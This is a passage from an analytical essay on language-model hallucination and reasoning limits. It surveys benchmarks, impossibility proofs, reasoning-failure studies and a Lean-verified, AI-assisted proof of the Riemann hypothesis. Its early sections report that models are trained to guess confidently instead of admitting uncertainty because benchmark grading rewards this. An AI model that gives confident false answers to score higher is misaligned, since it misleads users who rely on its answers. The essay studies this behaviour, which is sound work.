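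The theorem covers only base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, connected to a calculator, would never hallucinate if it returned "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system avoids errors by imitating human text poorly, so its δ is large. Post-training can move a language model in the same direction, because it no longer trains the model to imitate text.

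### Why guessing survives post-training

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade their models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will outscore the one that admits uncertainty.

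The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − k × (1 − p)

points for answering. The table gives this value for a wild guess, a fair guess and a near-certain answer.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
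| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

With no penalty, even the wild guess beats "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, answering pays only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula yields 3.)

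Kalai and colleagues want benchmark questions to include the confidence threshold, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. They want this in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would be outweighed by all the others. Stating the threshold also makes the grading fair, because the right level of caution depends on the use, and a model can't determine which level a test rewards unless the penalty for wrong answers is stated.

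This account is plausible, but it rests on an argument about incentives and a count of benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues didn't train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to see which hallucinated more. Developers can also reward abstention in training regardless of how leaderboards score it, and the large differences between companies' models suggest that some developers do.

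### Proofs that no model can avoid every error

Xu and co-authors argued in 2024 that hallucination is unavoidable for any LLM. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates this argument as a series of theorems. Its main proof uses diagonalization, a technique from Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets.

All possible models can be put in one numbered list and all possible questions in another. The true answer to the first question can then be defined as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second question as something other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. Since the list includes every possible model, no amount of training can produce one that is right about every question.

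The proof is valid, but it relies on facts chosen to make the models fail. It shows that for any list of models, there is some possible set of facts about which each model makes a mistake. It does not establish whether the models are wrong about the actual facts. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that they need a truth that can be defined outside the set of models.

The proof also counts any reply other than the true answer as a hallucination. By this definition, Kalai and colleagues' database hallucinates every time it returns "I don't know". Under the ordinary definition, a model that abstains when unsure has made no false statement, so the proof's conclusion doesn't follow.

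According to a further theorem, each model is wrong about infinitely many questions. But infinitely many errors can be extremely rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten, yet they make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers. The printed proof of the theorem also has a slip. To choose which model to contradict on question k, it takes the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so it contradicts each model only once. A different numbering fixes this.

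Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. A model that has to answer yes or no will therefore be wrong infinitely often. A system could avoid ever being wrong by running the program for an hour, answering "yes" if it stops, and otherwise saying that it doesn't know. Mohsin and colleagues rightly object that a refusal "reveals incompleteness", but an incomplete answer is much less harmful than a false one.

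Their argument about storage is more relevant to everyday use. A model of finite size can't hold an unlimited number of unrelated facts, so it must lose or distort some of them. Giving the model access to search helps in practice, but it still has to report its sources accurately, and current models often fail to.

These theorems apply to every computer program, so they give no reason to think that LeCun's world models, or any other rival to LLMs, would do better. It is more useful to study what a model loses by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The database with a calculator makes no false statements, but it is not much use because it declines to answer most questions.

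### Measuring abstention with AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience* to measure what a model knows and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. They work with Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. An AI system wrote the questions from academic and industry sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions, which models must answer without search.

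Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports the share of right answers and a net score, which is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The rate's denominator excludes right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, rather than how often it is wrong overall.

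Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of questions correctly. It therefore gets about 12% wrong and doesn't fully answer the remaining 9%. These figures give three very different error rates.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among all questions | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Wrong answers among right and wrong answers | 12 / 91 | 13% |
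| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 12 / 21 | 57% |

A headline could fairly report either 12% or 57%, but 57% would mislead most readers. A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrong on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B.

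Some commentators mix up the denominators of accuracy and hallucination rates. The website Live in the Future divided GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% by its accuracy of 57% to conclude that it gives 1.51 false answers for every correct one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that it didn't get right. It gave false answers to about 37% of all questions, or 0.65 for every correct answer, which is still a lot but less than half the published figure.

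The best evidence that developers can train models to abstain is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Its hallucination rate is 4%, so it is wrong on at most 4% of all the questions, a third of Fable's share. However, it also answers fewer questions. Its net score is no higher than Fable's, so it can be right on at most about 69%. Gemini might suit users who can't check its answers, but those who need an answer and can check it might prefer Fable.

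Hallucination rates vary widely among other models. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists rates from June, including 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The post attributes the highest rates to model size, but it also estimates that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are in the same size range, so size can't explain the 50-point gap between them. Differences in post-training are a more likely cause.

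Newer models don't always guess less. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 answered more often when unsure than Opus 4.8 did, and its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%, but its net score still rose by 7 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) found something similar when Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5. The hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, but as a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8%, and right answers rose by the same 1.8 points. The net score didn't change, as one would expect if the extra answers were right about half the time. When each wrong answer subtracts one point, guessing raises the score only if more than half the guesses are right.

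Overall, models have quickly become more knowledgeable and more cautious. When the test came out in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026, the best score was 44. Fable 5.2's score of 67 is from the newer version of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on that version than on the older one.

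Artificial Analysis has also started to do roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight in its main index of model ability and a low hallucination rate another 5%. For a model that gets half the questions right and a quarter wrong, and declines the rest, one more guess now raises the index only if it is more than about 67% likely to be right. But the formula can penalize very knowledgeable models for correct answers. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered a question it would otherwise have declined, its index score would fall slightly, because its wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. A stated penalty for each wrong answer would avoid this. The index also still includes HLE-Diamond, an exam that marks answers right or wrong.

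### HalluHard: long answers with sources

People use these models for more than short questions answered from memory. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code. Each conversation starts with one of 950 prepared questions. A second model then plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so the model being tested gives three answers. Outside coding, it has to cite a source for its factual claims.

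An automated judge then splits each answer into claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDFs. It marks a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims marked this way, with up to five claims checked per answer. For code, the judge marks the whole answer as a hallucination if it contains even one invented package, function or installation command.

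The table shows the hallucination rates of two leading models of early 2026.

| | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

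These figures don't mean that 60% of what Opus 4.5 wrote was false, because a true statement counts as a hallucination if the model attached the wrong source. Citing a paper accurately from memory is hard for anyone. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose specialised questions, and they note that models in the GPT-5 family had hallucination rates of around 1% on an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, even without search.

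Search helped a great deal on average, but with it GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on code. On research questions, search mostly got rid of missing or wrong references, such as the invented citations that have turned up in court filings. For Opus 4.5, the rate of these errors fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. Claims that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Part of the problem with unsupported claims came from the models' tools, which couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and a model with access to only an abstract may still write as though it had the full paper.

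In conversations that required citations, errors also tended to increase from turn to turn, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in later answers. In coding conversations, the error rate fell, probably because the questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

Reasoning before answering helped some models, but additional reasoning didn't always help further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. With more reasoning, it made more claims and cited more sources, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

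In a separate experiment that bears directly on Kalai and colleagues' theory, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but obscure works and about works they had made up. The real ones included works by little-known artists and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more often when the work didn't exist. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure work leaves some traces in the training text, enough for the model to recognise it but not to supply the details. A guess then has some chance of being right, so right-or-wrong grading would teach the model to guess.

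### When the false statement is already in the text

An AI agent often works from text that another model wrote, so it may have to deal with that model's hallucinations. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tests this with 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each question comes with one true piece of background and several false ones, none of which gives away the answer. The study compared 18 models with true and with false background, and sampled ten responses to each prompt.

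In *PHRBENCH*, false background information lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and within several model families the larger models lost more. The paper calls the greater losses of better models a "strong-model trap". GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, lost the most, falling from 61.6% to 44.7%. In the Qwen2.5 family, the model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 4.0 points and the one with 72 billion lost 8.0. But the larger Qwen model also pointed out and corrected the false premise more often, in 26% of responses compared with 8% for the smaller one.

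Part of this pattern comes from counting in percentage points, because a model that gets more questions right can lose more points. The small Qwen2.5 model lost 16% of its correct answers and the large one 15%. But in the Llama 3 family the proportional loss grew with size, from 5% to 15%, and GPT-5.2 lost 27%. Two of the weaker models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, lost 31% and 26%. Greater ability therefore doesn't seem to have protected models from false context, but the evidence that it makes them more vulnerable is mixed.

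False statements about the conditions of the problem did the most harm, while outdated scientific theories did almost none. A model isn't always wrong to accept a user's description of a problem, since people often ask about imaginary cases. GPT-5.2's answers averaged only about 45 tokens, and it openly corrected the false premise in under 4% of them. The study doesn't include any of the leading models released since then, so it can't show whether longer reasoning would fix this weakness.

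### How to test for a floor in use

A floor on false statements would be a rate that remains no matter how cautious the model is or how good its sources are. The impossibility proofs don't establish a floor, because they count declining to answer as failure. The benchmarks can't rule one out, because AA-Omniscience doesn't allow search and HalluHard doesn't give models a threshold of certainty for answering.

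A better test would combine the two. Researchers could take questions from real use, let the model search, and tell it to answer only above a stated level of confidence, such as 50%, 90% or 99%. For each level they would record how many questions the model answered and how many of those answers were wrong. Kalai and colleagues propose a similar comparison to check whether models follow such instructions. If the error rate kept falling towards zero as the threshold rose, and each new generation could answer more questions at the same error rate, the error rate would have no floor that matters in practice. If it levelled off at, say, 2% however high the threshold, the model would be making some false statements that it can't distinguish from what it knows. That result would have to appear across several generations and training methods before anyone could attribute it to more than the current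 models.

Checking the answers would be the hard part. HalluHard's judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Disagreement on that scale would hide an error floor of 1 or 2%. The sample would also have to be large, since even a model with no errors in 300 answers could have a true error rate of 1%. HalluHard's annotators took about ten hours to check some 120 claims. At that pace, 3,000 claims would take about 250 hours, which any large AI company could afford.

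## Do models reason or repeat patterns?

Missing knowledge doesn't explain every false answer. When DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the question contained all the information needed to answer it. Critics explain such errors by arguing that language models don't reason at all. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", systems that string together pieces of text according to how often those pieces occur together, without regard to meaning.

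Experiments can test whether a model reasons or repeats patterns by changing the names, numbers, wording or a familiar fact in a question while keeping the logic the same. A model that only matches patterns should fail on the changed question, because it answered the original correctly only by its resemblance to questions in the training text. The changes shouldn't matter to a model that reasons, because it works from the structure of the problem.

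Neither prediction holds exactly in practice. People can reason, but they make more mistakes when a problem is abstract or unfamiliar. A model might also reason in some cases and rely on familiar patterns in others. It is therefore more useful to ask how far accuracy falls on unfamiliar problems and whether the drop shrinks as models improve.

In their survey, Song and colleagues sort reasoning failures into three types. Fundamental failures usually come from the architecture and affect many tasks. Application-specific limitations belong to one area, such as moral judgment. In a robustness failure, a model seems competent until a minor change in the question changes its answer. Robustness failures are the most relevant here, because a model that does badly however the question is worded may just lack the knowledge.

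The types of failure overlap. For example, models give different answers when the same information comes in a different order, which the survey counts as both a fundamental failure and a robustness failure. It traces such biases to human habits in the training text, to the biases of the people who rate answers, and to a design in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens. Only the last cause is part of the architecture. The survey includes no tests of its own, and the models it discusses include GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-mini, which companies have since replaced with stronger ones.

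### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that a man named Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When a question followed the order of the training sentence, with the description first and the name second, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the question reversed the order, it was right about 0% of the time and was no more likely to pick the correct name than a random one.

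This happens because training on a sentence of the form "A is B" adjusts the weights to make B more likely after A, but does not make A more likely after B.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity child of a given parent only 33% of the time. People write far more about Tom Cruise than about his mother, which could explain the gap. The test with invented facts is stronger evidence because it rules out that explanation.

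However, the models could easily reverse "A is B" if the sentence was in the prompt, so they could draw the inference from text they were given but not from facts stored in their weights. This fits the pattern-matching hypothesis for recall but counts against it for reasoning about a given text.

Olga Golovneva and colleagues at Meta greatly reduced the reversal curse in 2024 by also training models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact, so the curse is a limit of the training method. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the original study. Asking a newer model the same questions would prove little, because the study's examples have become famous and probably appear in the newer model's training text in both directions.

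### GSM-Symbolic and the small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh, Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues at Apple tested language models on altered school maths problems. They turned 100 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Other versions had more steps, or an extra clause irrelevant to the answer.

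In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Accuracy | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| New names and numbers | 94.9% | 94.5% | 92.7% |
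| Two more relevant clauses | 88.0% | 89.1% | 94.0% |
| An irrelevant clause | 63.1% | 66.0% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.3 points when Apple's researchers changed the names and numbers in the questions, the change that should most directly expose a model that only matches patterns. Smaller models lost more, in one case about 9 points. The researchers also stressed how much a model's score varied between the 50 versions of the test, with a gap of over 12 points between the best and worst for one small model. But chance alone could produce such a gap. A model that answers each question correctly 80% of the time will have a standard deviation of 4 points on a test of 100 questions, and its best and worst scores over 50 such tests could easily differ by 18 points.

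The mistakes caused by the irrelevant clause are much harder to dismiss. School problems rarely include a number the pupil doesn't need, so a model may have learned to use every number it sees, and a child might make the same mistake for the same reason. But some models kept making it even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause, and one small model lost 65 points.

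All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. The most capable, o1-preview, was an early reasoning model. Adding an irrelevant clause to the problems lowered its accuracy by 17.5 points, compared with 32 points for GPT-4o.

### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

Several of the same researchers tested reasoning models in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Farajtabar and colleagues used puzzles they could make harder one step at a time without changing the rules.

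In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg to use along the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may not rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for 15. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

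The researchers tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on harder puzzles, but past a certain size every model's accuracy fell to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and failed completely by ten. As puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

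Marcus called this paper "pretty devastating to LLMs". Alex Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and listed Claude Opus as a co-author. He later said he had written it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but two of its objections are worth checking.

The first is that models ran out of space. They could write at most 64,000 tokens, and the test required every move in full. At about ten tokens a move, 15 disks would take some 330,000 tokens, so no model could have passed. But ten disks would take only about 10,000. The limit explains the failures on the largest towers, but it may not explain the collapse at around ten disks unless the model had used most of its space on reasoning.

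Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, and Apple's researchers had wrongly counted these cases as failures by the models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings.

Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models still struggled at about eight disks even when asked for the moves a few at a time, so lack of space did not fully explain their failures. On solvable river puzzles, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs, but a boat for four makes these puzzles easy because one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time.

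Later that year Elliot Meyerson and colleagues got a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to solve a 20-disk tower in 1,048,575 moves without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes how they supplied the strategy, gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, and had several copies vote. People had worked out the plan and divided up the work, so the experiment shows that a model can carry out a known procedure when each step is small. The collapse that Apple's researchers found was therefore a failure to sustain a long procedure in one continuous answer. That failure has some practical importance, but it can't show that the models' reasoning was an illusion.

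### What a transformer can compute in one pass

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Their proof assumes that the network stores its internal numbers with limited precision, as real networks do.

TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on. The circuits may get wider as the question gets longer, but the number of layers has to stay the same. They can add, multiply, sort and count. Computer scientists generally believe, but haven't proved, that they can't solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve quickly.

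Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time and asks where the first cup ended up. The effect of each swap depends on the swaps before it. A network can shorten the work by combining swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one result is left. That takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. If, as is generally believed, no method can handle any number of swaps in a fixed number of rounds, a network with a fixed number of layers must fail once there are enough swaps.

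GPT-3 had 96 layers, and 96 rounds of pairing would cover more swaps than anyone could write down. The theorem is more of an obstacle for problems without such a shortcut, such as predicting what an arbitrary computer program will do after 10,000 steps, where a single pass would quickly run out of layers.

Written steps remove this restriction. After each swap the model can write down the positions of the cups, so its next pass has to deal with only one more swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of written steps may grow as a polynomial of the question's length, such as its square, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The number of steps has to grow with the length of the question.

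The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. It also can't explain why the models collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi. A simple formula gives any move directly from its number in the sequence, so the puzzle doesn't require a long chain of dependent calculations and is well within what the models can compute in theory.

### Absurd World: football with the scoring reversed

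Tests from 2026 use much shorter problems, so length can't explain a model's mistakes. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty shootout in which two teams take five shots each. The model reads a commentary and has to say who won. In some versions a team scores by missing the net, the lowest score wins, or the players shoot a net into a ball. The counting is as easy as in an ordinary shootout, but the rules contradict what a model has read about football.

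They tested 14 models on 100 matches for each set of rules. They also ran a second version with three solved examples in the prompt. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Ordinary rules | A miss scores | A miss scores, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 99% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 91% | 74% |
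| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 94% | 89% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 81% | 48% | 7% |

Gemma's 7% is far worse than random guessing among the three possible answers, so the model was probably applying the ordinary rule. The study's two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and an Nvidia version of Llama, made no mistakes under any rules as long as the prompt had no examples. Although all the models predict the next token, some behaved like pattern-matchers on this test and others like reasoners.

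Albright and colleagues were surprised that adding examples lowered accuracy. Part of the drop comes from their method, because they took the questions for the second version from the half that models had found hardest. If all the original errors fell in that half, average accuracy there would have been about 89%, compared with the 82% they measured with examples. The selection can't explain the reasoning models' results, since those models had answered every question correctly in the first version. The examples must have interfered somehow, and seeing a stated rule applied correctly three times shouldn't make a reasoner lose track of it.

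The study's main experiment did not include any of 2026's leading models. A stronger model would be worth testing in the version with examples, though it could hardly improve on the 100% score in the version without examples.

### When a model knows the facts and doesn't use them

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate: Testing Reasoning Against Priors* by Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 2,925 descriptions. Each description fitted two similar scientists until an added fact ruled out one of them. In the paper's illustration, shortened here, a model is told that a physicist made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and must say whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model that responds to the association between relativity and Einstein will wrongly choose Einstein.

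A second set of 500 questions concerned everyday choices. A well-known question of this type is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

| Error rate | Scientists, little or no reasoning | Scientists, more reasoning | Everyday choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
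| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 36.4% |

(Gemini helped write the questions about scientists, so its lead there may not be reliable.)

Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding facts separately. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both simpler questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. This resembles the reversal curse in that models did well with facts in the prompt and much worse when they had to retrieve the same facts from their weights at the right moment.

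The everyday questions are more troubling because the prompt already contained the information needed to answer them. In one, a mechanic is waiting to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. At least one model recommended walking. The mistake is much like subtracting the small kiwis, and models far stronger than GPT-4o were still making such mistakes in 2026.

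Hu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain these errors, in which a common association from the training text overrides a rarer but correct one. However, the theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates, and so it assumes most of what it is meant to explain. Their data also count against the simplest version of the idea, because models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2's error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. Hu and colleagues reply that the errors depend on the link between a person and a particular award or institution, but they couldn't measure how often such links occur in the training text.

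OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which the study doesn't cover.

### How Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis

While models were making mistakes about tractors in these tests, models were also proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. If each whole number x had a chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, there would be about 78,630 primes below a million. There are 78,498, about 130 fewer. The hypothesis implies that the error for numbers up to n never grows much faster than the square root of n, which for a million is 1,000.

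Mathematicians usually state the Riemann Hypothesis as the claim that all "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on one line in the plane. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved that these zeros lie within 3/8 of that line.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the full text of a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, after months of work with Claude. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, it builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem. Stepanov used polynomials that vanish to a high multiplicity, as x³ does at zero, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate multiplicity with a long chain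 of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another.

Alpöge published the proof only as code for Lean, a proof-checking program. The code has about 17 million lines and some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a prose version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and said the true figure was 60,000.

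Nobody had to read it all to know that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A proof of a badly worded statement would be worthless.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
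- Two independent programs compared the theorem at the end of the code with Mathlib's statement, in case the code had quietly redefined a term.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, went through every step. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the result one day after its release.

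Alpöge also helped produce two proofs about blowup in fluids, with heavy use of AI. In blowup, a smooth flow breaks down after a finite time because some quantity in it grows without limit. He, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that blowup can happen in three dimensions under the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. He and Buckmaster wrote a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, which add friction.

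In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranks the three results by how "digested" they are. The Euler proof ranks first because people can read it and it also exists in Lean. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the Navier–Stokes proof is readable but incomplete. The Riemann proof ranks last because it exists only in Lean.

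### What the proofs refute

These results rule out the simple version of the parrot hypothesis. A system that could only repeat its training text, with a few names and numbers changed, could not have produced a proof that wasn't in that text. The result could still be called pattern-matching if methods of proof count as patterns, but then the hypothesis would lose the prediction that made it testable, which was that a model will fail on unfamiliar problems.

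Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but objects to the conclusions people have drawn from it. He argues that Claude could not have done it alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. That is a fair description of this proof, and such guidance makes the credit hard to divide. It applies less well to the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt, according to Quanta's reporting as summarised by Torres. Quanta counted 377 results, while Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts.

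Marcus also wrote that he had heard of no new techniques in the Riemann proof. Alpöge's account of the theta lifts suggests there is one, though other mathematicians will need time to judge how new the idea is. This bears on the claim that LLMs can't form new concepts, but one idea that few people yet understand won't settle it.

His more important objection concerns Lean. Suppose a model finds a valid way to prove a small step only once in 100 attempts. With a checker that rejects every bad attempt, 500 tries give it a 99.3% chance of success. Without one, a user would have to pick out each good argument from 99 bad ones. A system can therefore produce a flawless proof even if the model inside it is often wrong. The achievement still required more than blind search, since a model that guessed at random would never get through hundreds of thousands of connected steps. But a correct proof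 is weak evidence of how often the model's unchecked reasoning is correct.

Mathematics provides some evidence on this question. According to Aaronson, as of November 20 nobody had had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn. A certificate covers only the formal proof, however. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced its own solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and formalized it fully in Lean. Alexander Bastounis and colleagues then found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one, according to Torres. The formal proof could therefore be sound without confirming the explanation that people read.

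### Where nobody can check the answer

People on opposite sides of the debate largely agree about where such methods work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of AI, thinks they should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Marcus says that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics and difficult elsewhere. They disagree about how widely the methods apply. Yudkowsky includes research on AI itself, while Marcus expects little benefit for biology, business or robotics.

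Some questions outside mathematics have definite answers that take a long time to get. Mukunda gives the example of cancer, where researchers must wait years for living systems to respond to an experiment. A model could propose better treatments, but it couldn't rule out 99 bad ones in an afternoon. With an essay, even waiting may not show which version was best.

Skills learned on checkable problems may still carry over to other questions. Developers train reasoning largely on mathematics and code, yet in Hu and colleagues' test, more reasoning cut Claude's errors about scientists from 23.9% to 6.2%. DeepSeek's reasoning model also made far fewer errors than its ordinary one, but GPT-5.2 hardly improved and Gemini did slightly worse, so the transfer varies a great deal between models. The models had no checker available, but the questions had clear right answers.

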